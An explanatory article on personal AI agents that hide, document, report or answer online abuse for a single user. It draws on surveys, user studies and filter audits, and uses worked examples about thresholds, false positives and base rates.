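# Personal AI agents that filter, report and answer online abuse for the people they serve

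## What is a protective agent, and what can it do?

A protective agent is software that deals with online abuse on behalf of one person, its principal. It can hide abusive messages from the principal, keep copies as evidence, report them to someone who can act, or answer them, and it has some freedom to choose among these. People need such an agent because, on most platforms, they must read an abusive message before they can report it or block the sender.

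Most tools people have used so far are simpler than the word "agent" suggests. Some follow fixed rules, such as holding back every message from a stranger. Others score each message and hide the ones that score badly. Software built on a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes ordinary text) could also draft a complaint or a reply.

### Online abuse and how common it is

*Treating Online Abuse Like Spam*, by the free-expression group PEN America with Consumer Reports, counts harmful online behaviour as abuse when it targets a person or group and is severe or pervasive. Insults are the everyday form, and they can become hate speech when they target someone's religion, ethnicity, gender or sexuality. Abusers may also threaten people with violence or exposure. In a pile-on, many accounts target one person, and the volume of messages does harm even when no single message would.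 Doxxing means maliciously publishing private details such as a home address. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) defines image-based sexual abuse as creating, taking or sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to share them.

*Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026) found that 24.9 per cent of 10,593 online adults had experienced online abuse or harassment in the previous twelve months, and 39.8 per cent at some point in their lives. In the past year, 4.4 per cent had received hurtful messages, 3.1 per cent had experienced hate speech, 2.5 per cent stalking or repeated harassment, and 1.3 per cent doxxing. For 0.9 per cent, somebody had shared sensitive or intimate images without their consent. The respondents came from paid online panels, not a random sample. The headline figure is also very broad.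 Its largest category, at 7.1 per cent, is impersonation, which includes hacked accounts, and a message filter does nothing about those.

A filter that screens out only strangers would miss abuse from people the user knows. In the Australian survey, strangers were behind nearly half of the most recent incidents, but in about a third of the stalking and harassment cases the offender was a partner, a former partner or a relative.

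People with public jobs get far more online abuse. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of women in public life for UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality. Three quarters of the journalists and media workers had experienced online violence in their work, and 42 per cent linked it to offline harm such as stalking or assault. The researchers recruited through professional networks, so the percentages do not describe all women journalists. In a second brief from the same survey, Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that 45 per cent of the journalists and media workers censored themselves on social media in response to online violence.

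A journalist might publish an investigation one evening and wake to 2,000 replies. Most are insults, but one is a credible threat from somebody who seems to know where she lives, and several are from sources with information for her next story who may not write again. She would need about five and a half hours to read all the replies at ten seconds each. Deleting them all would be quick, but she would lose both the threat and the sources' messages.

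### Who does the filtering

The platform could deal with the abuse for the journalist. *Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) calls this platform moderation, in which one decision about a message applies to everybody. Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, plainly calls for that. But whether a message is abusive often depends on who is speaking to whom, so a single standard for billions of people fits badly. Automated systems miss hate aimed at marginalised groups and also remove posts in which members of those groups reclaim a slur or answer back. In the journalist's case, the several hundred people calling her an idiot may not have broken any rule.

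She could also use the platform's settings. X lets users mute accounts and keywords. Instagram hides comments that contain certain offensive words and lets users add their own. TikTok has a mode that hides comments from strangers, and the livestreaming service Twitch has a filter with four levels of strictness. PEN America complains that users mostly have to choose between keyword lists, which are transparent but laborious, and preset filters, most of which can only be turned on or off and give users no easy way to see what they removed.

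She could also use middleware, which is third-party software that sits between a user and a platform and changes what the user sees or does there. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2025) starts from a definition by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who had in mind products that let people shape their own feeds. Zuckerman and Brickman found a wider range in use, and their main example of a protective tool is Block Party. Its founder, the software engineer Tracy Chou, had received a death threat on Twitter. Twitter let her block the sender but gave her no easy way to block the accounts that had liked or reposted the threat, so Block Party added one.

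A protective agent tries to be what the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure calls a "loyal client", software that puts its user's interests first, in this case by dealing with online abuse. A web browser is a loyal client when it blocks pop-ups that advertisers want shown. Plenty of other middleware doesn't protect anyone. The Initiative's *A Taxonomy of Middleware* also covers marketing dashboards and an app that offers to show Instagram users who has been viewing their profile, which a stalker might find as useful as anyone else would.

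### What happens to a message

The agent reads each reply, judges it, chooses an action, records what it did and adjusts when the principal corrects it.

A protective agent can filter, report or answer only the abuse it can read. Replies, direct messages and email sit in different places, and an agent may have access to only one of them. PEN America cites research in which a language model detected rule-breaking content better when it could read the whole conversation.

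The crudest way to judge a message is to check it against a list of words, which an abuser can evade by changing a letter. Block Party judged the sender rather than the text, using rules of thumb. A classifier is a model that gives a message a label or a score, such as the probability that it is abusive. In 2017, Google's Jigsaw unit launched a widely used classifier, Perspective API, which scored comments for "toxicity", meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Toxicity is a sensible thing to measure in comments under a newspaper article, but a dangerous message could score close to zero if it is polite, such as a courteous note that mentions which train the journalist takes home.

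An agent acts on a message only when the message's score is above a threshold that somebody has set. If the agent hides everything above 0.8, a reply that scores 0.7 gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 hides that reply, along with other borderline messages, some of them harmless. A harmless message that the agent treats as abuse is a false positive, and abuse that it treats as harmless is a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Reddit lets its volunteer moderators choose whether its harassment filter catches fewer comments more accurately or more comments less accurately.

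Even a very accurate filter can hide messages the journalist needs to see. Suppose the agent flags and hides 1,500 of her 2,000 replies, and 1,470 of those are abusive. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, is 98 per cent. The 30 messages hidden by mistake may include every message from a source. The threat is probably among the 1,470, so she has not seen it even though the classifier was right to flag it.

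So the choice of action matters as much as the score. Instead of deleting a message, the agent can blur it, cover it with a warning or quarantine it in a separate folder for later review. Over three rounds of questions, Luther and colleagues asked 40 activists in Germany who had been targets of hate speech to design an imaginary tool for Instagram. For every part of the app, the activists wanted to be able to check what the tool had done and reverse it. In feeds filled by an algorithm, they wanted the tool to do most of the filtering with little setup. In conversations, where they knew what kind of harm to expect, they more often asked to enter their own terms. Nobody had used the tool they were describing, but their answers suggest that one setting for the whole account would be too coarse.

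Someone other than the principal can review the messages. Squadbox, an email tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, forwarded mail from everyone except verified contacts to a "squad" of friends, who either passed it on or quarantined it. The journalist might ask an editor to check her quarantine for threats and messages from sources before she looks at it.

The agent also keeps a record of the message, the sender, the time and its own action. She needs this record to check the agent's work and may need it as evidence. Finally, she can correct the agent, and each correction gives it some evidence of what she counts as abuse. Reddit's moderators can move a harmless message out of the filtered folder and report an abusive one that the filter missed. TikTok's comment filter hides comments that resemble ones the user has already disliked, reported or deleted.

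### Four levels of action

An agent's possible actions differ most in how they affect other people. Hiding a reply from the journalist alone affects others least, because the sender can still post and everyone else can still read the reply. PEN America bases its own proposal on changing only what the user sees. Some features that look similar affect other people more. When YouTube holds a comment for review, nobody sees it until the channel owner approves it. When Block Party blocked everyone who had liked an offensive tweet, it cut off people who might never have written to the user.

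Documenting comes next, because the agent now builds a file on other people, with their account names, their words and perhaps their pictures. Nothing happens to them until the principal uses the file, but she may take it to her employer, the platform or the police. A quarter of the women in the UN Women survey had gone to the police about online violence. TRFilter, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation launched for journalists on Twitter in 2022, worked at this level and the one before it. It used Perspective's scores to find abuse and let journalists save, mute or block in bulk.

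When an agent reports abuse, it asks somebody else to use their power. After a notice, meaning a formal report that asks a platform to remove content, the person who sent the reported message can lose the post or their account. A mistaken report may therefore get a stranger penalized for something harmless, whereas wrongly hiding a message harms the principal and whoever was trying to reach her.

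When an agent replies to abuse, it speaks for the principal in front of the abuser and often an audience. Counterspeech, a public or private reply meant to discourage abuse or reduce its effect, is the most exposed action an agent can take and the hardest to undo. An agent can return a quarantined message to the inbox, and a platform can restore a post, but neither can undo a bad reply for the people who have already read it. This order is only a rule of thumb, since a thousand mistaken reports would do more damage than one mild answer.

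### Three technical routes

How far up that scale an agent can go depends partly on how it connects to the platform. The official way is through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software read from a platform and act on it. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure calls this server-side access. The software sends requests to the platform's computers, including requests to make changes such as blocking an account. This gives an agent powerful capabilities, but the platform can withdraw access. Block Party and TRFilter both depended on Twitter's API. After Elon Musk bought the company, now X, it sharply raised the price of access, and neither tool could keep working as designed. Block Party now helps people tighten their privacy settings instead.

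A browser extension avoids the API by rewriting a page inside the user's browser after the page has arrived, which the Initiative calls client-side access. Tournesol, for example, adds recommendations chosen by its community to YouTube, and Zuckerman and Brickman found no sign that YouTube had acted against it. A protective extension could blur replies in the same way. However, it handles only what the browser loads, so a reply it hides on the journalist's laptop will still appear in the app on her phone.

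An AI browser, in which a model reads pages and clicks on them while the user is logged in, does not fit neatly on either side of the Initiative's line. It works on the user's machine, but its click on "block" or "report" reaches the platform's servers just as if the user had pressed the button. It can therefore act at all four levels, possibly without the platform's agreement. The Initiative calls software that works with a platform without its express permission "adversarial interoperability", and disputes of this kind have already reached the courts.

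Outside software does not need to work around a platform built on an open protocol, which is a published set of technical rules. The social network Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which lets different organisations host accounts, build apps and run moderation. In March 2024, Bluesky announced the release of Ozone, the tool its own moderators use, and opened its labelling system to outsiders the same week.

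In the system Bluesky describes, a labelling service, or labeller, publishes labels that apply to a post, an account, a list or a feed. A label is a claim about the content, such as "rude" or "satire", and does not remove anything. Its definition sets three things: whether it informs or raises an alert; whether it blurs the whole post, only the pictures and video, or nothing; and whether the default is to hide, warn or ignore. The servers that supply posts to apps collect the labels and attach them at an app's request. The app then applies the user's settings.

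Suppose a press-freedom group runs a labeller and the journalist subscribes to it. The labeller marks several hundred of the replies she receives as insults and one as a threat. She sets insults to "hide" and threats to "warn", so the threat still appears, but behind a cover. A colleague who subscribes to the same labeller but ignores its insult label sees all the insults. If the journalist wants to report a message, she picks which of her labellers should receive the report, though a labeller need not accept reports.

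Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* describes labels as one of three layers of moderation, alongside network takedowns, which filter content out of the APIs, and the user's own mutes and blocks. Bluesky's in-house labelling is built into its app, so anyone who objects to it has to use a different app. An outside labeller may rely on a team of people, a vote or an AI model. The AT Protocol documentation describes a rules engine called Osprey that can use language models and other classifiers. People can review the classifiers' reports, or the system can act on them automatically.

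A labeller is not quite a protective agent, because it gives every subscriber the same labels and only the settings are personal. Somebody could run one for a single journalist, but labellers serve their labels to the wider network, so her abusers might be able to look up which of their messages it had flagged. *AT Moderation Architecture*, a 2025 document on the network's design, predicts that moderation services will be the hardest part to sustain independently, in both people and money. It suggests that the makers of branded apps support them, which would make the outside filter depend on an app company again.

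## How does the agent learn what its user counts as abuse?

An agent that serves one person has to learn which messages that person wants hidden, whereas a Bluesky labeller gives every subscriber the same labels. The user can list words, set a sensitivity level, mark messages one by one or describe unwanted messages in ordinary sentences. These methods require different amounts of work from the user and lead to different mistakes about what the user wants.

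### Why one standard doesn't suit everyone

Rahaman and Sen (2026), in *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication*, measured how much people disagree about the same message. The paper is a lightly revised version of work they first presented at a workshop in 2019, so its filters are much simpler than today's language models. They collected tweets by searching for words associated with harassment. About 360 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, then read 75 tweets each. For each tweet, they rated how intense the harassment was, on a five-step scale from "none" to "extreme", and said whether they would want to filter it. Five workers judged each tweet, and the study collected about 26,500 responses in total.

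All five workers agreed on only 18 per cent of the tweets. On about 38 per cent one worker dissented, and on about 45 per cent they split three to two. Even a general filter that always gave the majority's answer would therefore have differed from about a quarter of the individual responses. The workers were reading tweets aimed at other people, though, and people under attack might agree with each other more often or less often.

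Workers wanted to filter more tweets as the harassment they perceived became more intense. At lower intensities the kind of harassment also mattered, but at high intensities they wanted most of it filtered, whatever the kind. So personal differences matter most for milder messages, and people disagree about which messages are mild. In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 disabled social media users and showed them mock-ups of filters in small groups. One participant said patronising comments got to him more than outright hate speech, because he could block a hateful commenter but felt he had to educate a patronising one. A filter that hid only the most hostile messages would still show him the patronising comments that bother him more.

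### Word lists and sensitivity settings

A word list is transparent but laborious, because the user has to think of every word and every spelling. One of Heung and colleagues' participants said she was constantly adding variations of ableist phrases to hers. Another added "herbal" because spammers kept offering herbal cures for her chronic illness, and then worried about losing genuine comments about herbal tea. Luther and colleagues describe FilterBuddy, a tool that saves some of this work by generating spelling variants and letting users import and share lists, but it can't distinguish between those two uses of "herbal" either.

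A sensitivity setting takes almost no effort, because the user only moves the threshold of a classifier that somebody else has trained. Most of the disabled participants disliked this kind of setting. One compared it to asking whether somebody had punched you mildly or really punched you. They preferred separate on/off switches for types of ableism, such as accusations of faking a disability or sexual comments, though a few were happy with one switch for everything. Several said switches are also easier to use with a screen reader or limited hand movement.

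This is consistent with Rahaman and Sen's finding that intensity strongly predicts what people filter, because their workers rated the intensity themselves. A slider relies on somebody else's ranking of messages from mild to severe, and a user who would rank them differently can't correct that by moving the slider.

### Learning from the user's own choices

The agent can also learn from examples. Rahaman and Sen used three standard classification methods to train a separate filter for each worker on about 60 tweets the worker had labelled, then tested it on other tweets the same worker had labelled. For a large majority of workers, the personal filter predicted their choices better than a general filter trained on the majority's verdicts. The paper shows this only in a graph and gives no average gain.

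Rahaman and Sen also compared their methods with a crude rule that hides everything if the worker filtered more than half of their tweets, and otherwise hides nothing. Their best method, naive Bayes, beat this rule for 136 workers, lost to it for 52 and tied for 169, so for most workers it did no better than a rule that ignores the tweet's text. The other two methods only narrowly came out ahead. Support vector machines won for 166 workers and lost for 149, and random forests won for 143 and lost for 132.

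The personal filters were most accurate for people who hid nearly everything or nearly nothing. They were less accurate for selective people, who have the most use for a filter. Much of their advantage over the general filter may therefore have come from learning how strict each person was, rather than what that person objected to. Sixty tweets may be too few for a filter to learn what someone objects to.

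Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, tried to learn the kind of abuse as well as the amount. Their system, PRISM, uses several language-model agents to judge a message on ten dimensions, including insult, dehumanisation and violence. It keeps a separate threshold for each dimension, starting from the average user's and adjusting after every decision:

new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × the message's score

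The learning rate α starts near 0.3 and falls to 0.1 by the hundredth decision. Suppose the journalist's threshold for insults is 0.6 and she hides a message that scored 0.4. If this is her tenth decision, α is 0.28 and the threshold drops to 0.544. After a hundred decisions, the same action would lower it only to 0.58. If she leaves a message visible that scored more than 0.1 above the threshold, the same formula raises the threshold.

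The rule is imprecise because it lowers every threshold that the hidden message scored below. If she hid a message for being insulting and it scored zero for violence, the rule would also lower her violence threshold, though she had expressed no view about violence.

Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on stored judgements rather than with live users. The judgements came from 100 people who had each rated between 10 and 25 social media comments. PRISM's average F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of unwanted messages that a filter catches), was 81.5 per cent. A single language model with the same personal profiles averaged 74.5 per cent, and one filter applied to everybody averaged 61.8 per cent. PRISM caught 750 of the 752 comments that the raters considered hateful, but it also flagged 311 of the 950 they considered neutral, almost a third.

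The personal versions also beat the general filter after only two ratings per person. Two ratings can't reveal much about anyone, so part of the gain is probably due to the general filter being weak.

### Describing abuse in plain language

With a language model, the journalist could write a policy such as "hide insults about my appearance, but show me criticism of my reporting". *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with labelling examples and writing rules. The researchers asked 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", so that the filters could be checked against that person's own judgments. Participants then had 15 minutes to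 build a filter with each method.

| Method | Comments reviewed, on average | Recall compared with prompting | F1 compared with prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling examples | 133 | 0.205 lower | 0.141 lower |
| Writing rules | 127 | 0.232 lower | 0.105 lower |
| Prompting a language model | 53 | – | – |

Prompting caught more of the unwanted comments, with no significant difference in precision. People also had to read fewer than half as many comments, which matters when the comments are abusive. But on average participants reached 95 per cent of their best F1 score within five minutes and then struggled to improve. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comment because making existing ones more specific took more thought.

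Each method had different problems. People who labelled examples had nowhere to state a principle, and one worried that if the bad comments all mentioned Texas, the classifier would learn to remove any comment that mentioned Texas. A participant who wrote rules wanted to catch attacks on organisations, but combining a list of insults with a list of organisations didn't capture who was insulting whom. The language model removed the comment "Jessica is the best" for no reason its user could see. It sometimes kept comments that people had pasted in as examples of what to remove, and it didn't reliably distinguish real threats from casual uses of the word "shoot". The model dates from 2023, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

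Participants had no clear favourite among the methods. They found labelling easiest when they had only a feeling about what they disliked, rules easiest for a specific subject such as a particular bombing, and prompts easiest when they had a clear, general preference.

That suggests combining them, as Wang, Yurechko and Zhang later did in *Promptimizer* (2025). The user writes a short description and then labels 20 comments. The system prioritizes comments that the model labeled inconsistently across five runs, since these are likely to expose gaps in the description. It then rewrites the description to fit the user's labels. When the user later finds a mistake, they can explain what was wrong and choose between suggested revisions. In a test with 16 people, three rounds of revision raised the average F1 score from 0.71 to 0.76. Fully automatic revision did about as well, at 0.75, but all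 16 preferred having a say in the changes.

The same researchers built this method into Puffin, a working tool for YouTube, and ten creators used it for three weeks. Each spent about three hours on the study, and together they made 41 filters, 23 of which dealt with unwanted comments such as threats, scams or speculation about the creator's relationships. Six of the ten wanted to keep using it. The trial shows that people without technical training can build their own filters, but it didn't measure whether they saw less abuse.

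*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with examples on newer models. It used 4,000 Bluesky posts and Bluesky's own policy, so it tested one standard for everybody. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples, but using examples took about three times as much time and money. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, so small differences in F1 mean little.

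More detailed label definitions made a bigger difference. Models given only the labels' names and short descriptions flagged far too many posts, and adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number they flagged. A journalist who just tells her agent to "hide abuse" should therefore expect it to hide too much.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that even a carefully written policy can't guarantee how a model will behave. The policy is only one of several instructions, and those from the model's developer take priority. This is a position paper with no experiment, but *Case as Judge* (2026) also warns that small changes in wording can alter decisions about the same message. If the journalist adds a sentence to her policy to catch a new insult, her agent may start mishandling messages it used to get right.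 She could catch such errors by testing each new version on messages she has already judged.

*Case as Judge* proposes a different safeguard. The system stores earlier decisions, and each stored case that closely resembles a new message counts as one vote on that message. A moderator can change the outcome by relabeling the relevant cases, without changing the models.

### What targets ask for

Most participants in Heung and colleagues' study preferred having an abusive comment hidden behind a warning to having it removed. The warning let them decide whether to read the comment depending on how they felt that day. Many liked a warning that named the type of ableism, partly because it showed why the system had acted, though some said that on a bad day even the name would upset them. Most disliked a version in which AI reworded the insult more gently. They found it patronising, and everyone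 else would still see the original.

Participants also wanted to check what the filter was hiding and undo its mistakes. Some said they needed to see threats for their own safety. Others wanted all the hate removed, and a couple wanted the "view original comment" button removed too, because they knew they would press it. One guessed she would press it about 80 per cent of the time.

The activists in Luther and colleagues' Delphi study had similar priorities. In a Delphi study, participants see the group's earlier answers and can reconsider their own. Of the 58 activists who began, 40 completed all three rounds. In the last round, they divided a limited number of points among possible features. For comments, they ranked the ability to choose what happens to detected hate speech first, word filters second and the ability to change the filter's decisions third.

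The researchers listed the first two features, while the activists suggested the third themselves, so it is more telling. Neither study had a representative sample. Heung and colleagues recruited people who had disclosed a disability online, and many of the activists worked in left-wing or LGBTQIA+ movements. Both groups were also judging tools they had never used.

### Hard cases

A filter that uses only the text of a message can't tell when a slur has been reclaimed. One disabled participant uses the word "cripple" with other disabled people but would be very upset to hear it from somebody who wasn't disabled. A word list hides the message in both cases, and a text classifier can't separate the two if the wording is identical. A written policy can state the exception, but to apply it the agent needs to know whether the sender is disabled.

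Participants suggested exempting friends' accounts from the filter, which is quick to set up and also allows for banter. However, the filter would still catch a friendly stranger who uses the word in solidarity, and it would let through abuse from an exempted partner, relative or other trusted person who turns hostile.

How the agent should treat banter and quarrels also depends on who is being addressed. In the Puffin trial, two commenters insulted each other under a creator's video, and her filter for personal attacks didn't distinguish their insults from attacks on her. Wang and colleagues report that participants wanted the tool to take account of the surrounding thread. Another creator's filter for irrelevant comments largely failed because Puffin had no information about the video. A more capable model wouldn't solve either problem unless it also had access to the thread or the video.

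During an attack, what a person is willing to read can change within hours, and an agent that learns gradually will lag behind. Suppose the journalist has already made a hundred decisions in PRISM and her insult threshold is 0.6. She would have to read and hide 14 messages scoring 0.4 before the threshold dropped below 0.45. It would then recover slowly, because it rises only when she leaves a message visible that scored well above it, and the agent will already have hidden most of those. Unless she goes through her quarantine, the threshold may stay as low as the attack left it, and an abuser might try to cause this.

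A temporary mode would suit the journalist better than a permanent change to her filters. The activists asked for a "Safe Space Mode" that would set all filters for Instagram's video feed to their strictest level, and for presets that they could choose for each post before publishing it. The journalist could switch to a strict preset on the evening her investigation appears and switch back a week later, without teaching the agent that she always wants strict filtering.

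Some people don't know what they want hidden until they have seen it. Labelling examples suits them best, but they have to read the abuse to do it, and they may change their minds about their first labels. One participant in the *Promptimizer* test changed several from "catch" to "not catch" after seeing how the filter applied them. Gajewska and colleagues suggest letting users subscribe to profiles written by trusted civil society organisations, which would spare users some of the labelling. The journalist could also ask her editor to label the first batch. Either way, she would start with somebody else's idea of abuse, which may not match hers. When two of Rahaman and Sen's workers judged the same tweet, they disagreed about two times in five.

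## What goes wrong when filtering is delegated?

An agent that has an accurate record of its user's preferences will still misclassify some messages. The share of hidden messages that it should have shown depends on how much abuse the user is receiving, which can change overnight.

Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of abusive messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. In a quiet year the journalist receives 100,000 messages, of which 1 per cent are abusive. The filter flags 900 of the 1,000 abusive messages and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 5,850 messages it hides are abusive, a precision of about 15 per cent.

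Then her investigation appears and she receives 1,000 messages in one night, 40 per cent of them abusive. The same filter flags 360 abusive messages and 30 harmless ones, so its precision is now about 92 per cent. Its precision has risen only because a much larger share of the messages is abusive. A message from a source has the same one-in-twenty chance of being quarantined in both periods.

The probability that a message with a given score is abusive changes too. Suppose the developers calibrated their classifier on data that were half abusive, and four in five messages scoring 0.8 were abuse. A score of 0.8 then multiplies the odds of abuse by four. In the quiet year, those odds start at 1 to 99, so a message with that score has only about a 4 per cent chance of being abusive. In the pile-on, they start at 40 to 60, and the chance is about 73 per cent. An agent that keeps the same cut-off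 score all year will hide too much in quiet months or too little during an attack.

### When the agent should act

The right threshold also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a message is abusive, C_wrong the cost of acting on a harmless message and C_miss the cost of leaving an abusive one alone. Acting does damage only if the message is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

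p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

The table applies this rule to four actions. The costs are invented, and the unit is the harm of reading one insult.

| Action | Cost if the message is harmless | Cost of not acting on abuse | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine it for a daily check | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Delete it unread | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Report it to the platform | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
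| Answer it in public | 49 | 1 | 0.98 |

A harmless message reaches the journalist a day late if the agent quarantines it, and never if the agent deletes it. A wrongful report can lead to a stranger losing their account, and a public reply that accuses a friendly reader of abuse embarrasses both the reader and the journalist. The agent should therefore quarantine the pile-on message with a 73 per cent chance of being abusive, but not delete, report or answer it.

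The rule works well only if the harms are estimated accurately, and they differ from one message to the next. If delaying a message from a known source by a day would do the journalist 10 units of harm, the quarantine threshold for that sender should be 0.91 instead of 0.20. An agent can make that adjustment only if it knows who her sources are.

### How often real filters are wrong

Few filters reach the error rates in these examples. Twitch's AutoMod is a machine-learning filter that holds back chat messages until the streamer or a moderator approves them. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested it on channels that only the research team could see. One bot posted more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, a second recorded what appeared in the chat, and a third recorded what AutoMod held back. The researchers set the filters for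 discrimination and slurs to their maximum.

| Test messages | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| Messages written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| Machine-written implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit hate from Twitter | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

Messages written to fool classifiers account for much of the overall false-alarm rate of 16 per cent, so the social media posts are a better guide to ordinary use. If AutoMod performed as well on the journalist's messages in the quiet year as it did on those posts, it would catch 190 of the 1,000 abusive messages and flag about 8,900 harmless ones. Only about 2 per cent of the messages it flagged would be abusive. This figure somewhat understates AutoMod's precision, because the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, and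 some of the "harmless" posts it flagged had offended at least one of them.

AutoMod relied heavily on slurs. Shukla and colleagues took 110 slur-free offensive posts that it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs for those groups. AutoMod then caught all 110. It also evaluated each message in isolation. When the researchers posted 100 hateful messages, it blocked 35, and when they mixed in 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35. A filter like this can't take into account that a pile-on is under way.

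The same reliance on words produced false alarms. Twitch's rules allow sensitive terms in educational or empowering messages, so the researchers had a language model write such messages around 20 sensitive phrases. One said that LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically. AutoMod flagged 89.5 per cent of these messages at its "Some" setting and 98.5 per cent at "Maximum". The same change raised the share of implicitly hateful Twitter posts it caught from 6.3 to only 6.4 per cent. Every harmless message in this test contained a phrase likely to set off the filter, so the rate of false alarms in ordinary chat would be much lower. But a streamer who responds to abuse by turning the filter up may block more friendly messages while catching almost no more implicit hate.

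Language models do better at spotting hate that contains no slurs. Shukla and colleagues gave seven of them Twitch's guidelines and found that they outperformed AutoMod. However, newer systems can also flag too many harmless comments. PRISM caught nearly every hateful comment in its test but also flagged almost a third of the neutral ones. At those rates, it would hide 997 of the journalist's 1,000 abusive messages in the quiet year, along with about 32,400 harmless ones, so only 3 per cent of the messages it hid would be abusive. The real figure should be higher, because neutral comments in a hate-speech study are probably harder to judge than a reader's thank-you note.

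Majumdar and colleagues' test on random Bluesky posts is closer to normal conditions, because few of the posts were harmful. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60, so either it missed at least 40 per cent of the harmful posts or at least 40 per cent of its flags were wrong. These figures are rough because there were so few harmful posts, but a current language model still doesn't remove the base-rate problem.

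### Threats the user needs to see

An agent can also do harm by classifying a message correctly. A credible threat is abusive, so a good filter hides it, but the journalist needs to see it to call the police or take another route home. Google's Tune, an experimental browser extension, let people turn down the "toxicity" of comments. Heung and colleagues quote its warning that it wasn't meant for direct targets of harassment, who may need to see threats for their safety. One of their participants said that if a threat was serious, the police or somebody else should be told.

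Hiding a message protects the journalist only from reading it. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, told PEN America that an insult she never sees can't make her sad. But a post with her home address endangers her whether she sees it or not, and hiding it leaves her unaware of the danger. A false rumour under her article can also damage her reputation without her knowing. Michelle Ferrier, who founded an organisation that helps journalists facing abuse, warned that a filter can increase fear because its user doesn't know what is going on.

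### Messages that should have got through

When an agent hides a harmless message, the sender and the recipient may both fail to notice. The source thinks the journalist has read the message and ignored it, while she thinks nobody wrote. Her sources may also be more likely than other people to trigger the filter, because people reporting violence or threats have to describe them. Participants in Heung and colleagues' study expected this problem with comments in which disabled people quote the abuse they have received. One feared damaging friendships by missing messages, because many disabled people live in isolated communities and have found their closest connections online.

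False alarms also affect some people more than others. PEN America cites a 2019 study in which hate-speech classifiers wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard American English. Google's Jigsaw unit found that its early models rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because "gay" had appeared mostly in insults in the training data. Jigsaw retrained the models on friendly sentences containing the word. These are older classifiers, but the AutoMod audit found a similar weakness in a filter in use in early 2025, and it cites another 2025 audit that found this weakness in several commercial moderation services.

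A filter's average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. A filter with a 5 per cent rate overall might wrongly flag 2 per cent of messages from five-sixths of the journalist's readers and 20 per cent from the other sixth. If that sixth shares a dialect or an identity, she will gradually hear less from that community.

She could find these mistakes by checking what the agent hides, but she has less reason to check as the filter improves. At 15 per cent precision, most of what she finds in quarantine is messages she would want. At 98 per cent, she has to read about 49 abusive messages to find one that doesn't belong there. After a few fruitless checks she might reasonably stop, and she would then miss any message from a source that the agent quarantined. The agent would still be using the low threshold that made sense only because she was checking every day.

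### Treating abuse like spam

PEN America and Consumer Reports propose that platforms treat abuse roughly as email services treat spam, an idea the technology journalist Sarah Jeong explored in a 2015 book. In the 2025 version, a filter would move suspected abuse from comments, replies and direct messages into a single dashboard. The user could then review it, ask a trusted person to review it, or ignore it. The dashboard would blur messages by default and keep a copy as evidence even if the sender deleted the original. The proposal draws on interviews and existing tools, and most of its parts have been available somewhere, but it isn't a trial of the whole design.

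Quarantining messages is better than deleting them because mistakes can be reversed, but an agent can quarantine only the messages that reach it. In the Twitch audit, some messages appeared neither in the chat nor in AutoMod's review queue. Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch had already blocked them, since most contained particular slurs. More than half of the test messages expressing hatred about sex, sexuality or gender were missing from both places. If an earlier filter removes a harmless message, the journalist can't recover it from her agent's quarantine.

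Reviewing the quarantine also exposes her to the abuse that the filter caught. In the pile-on of 1,000 messages, she would have to look through 360 abusive messages to recover 30 harmless ones, or 12 for each message recovered. The filter missed another 40, so she would end up seeing all 400. In the quiet year, she would find more than five harmless messages for every abusive one. Review is most unpleasant during an attack, which is also when she most needs to find the threat. Andrew Losowsky, who oversees the comment platform Coral, told PEN America that looking through a spam folder full of fake Viagra adverts takes a very different emotional toll from looking through personal abuse.

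For some people, much of the benefit of filtering is choosing when to read the abuse. For *Squadbox*, Mahar, Zhang and Karger (2018) interviewed 18 people who had been harassed online. Many wanted to read the messages, but not mixed in with email from friends or their boss. One, a columnist, felt she needed to understand readers who disagreed with her. Quarantine gives her what she wants even if she eventually reads everything in it. It does much less for someone who never wants to see the abuse but can't risk missing a message.

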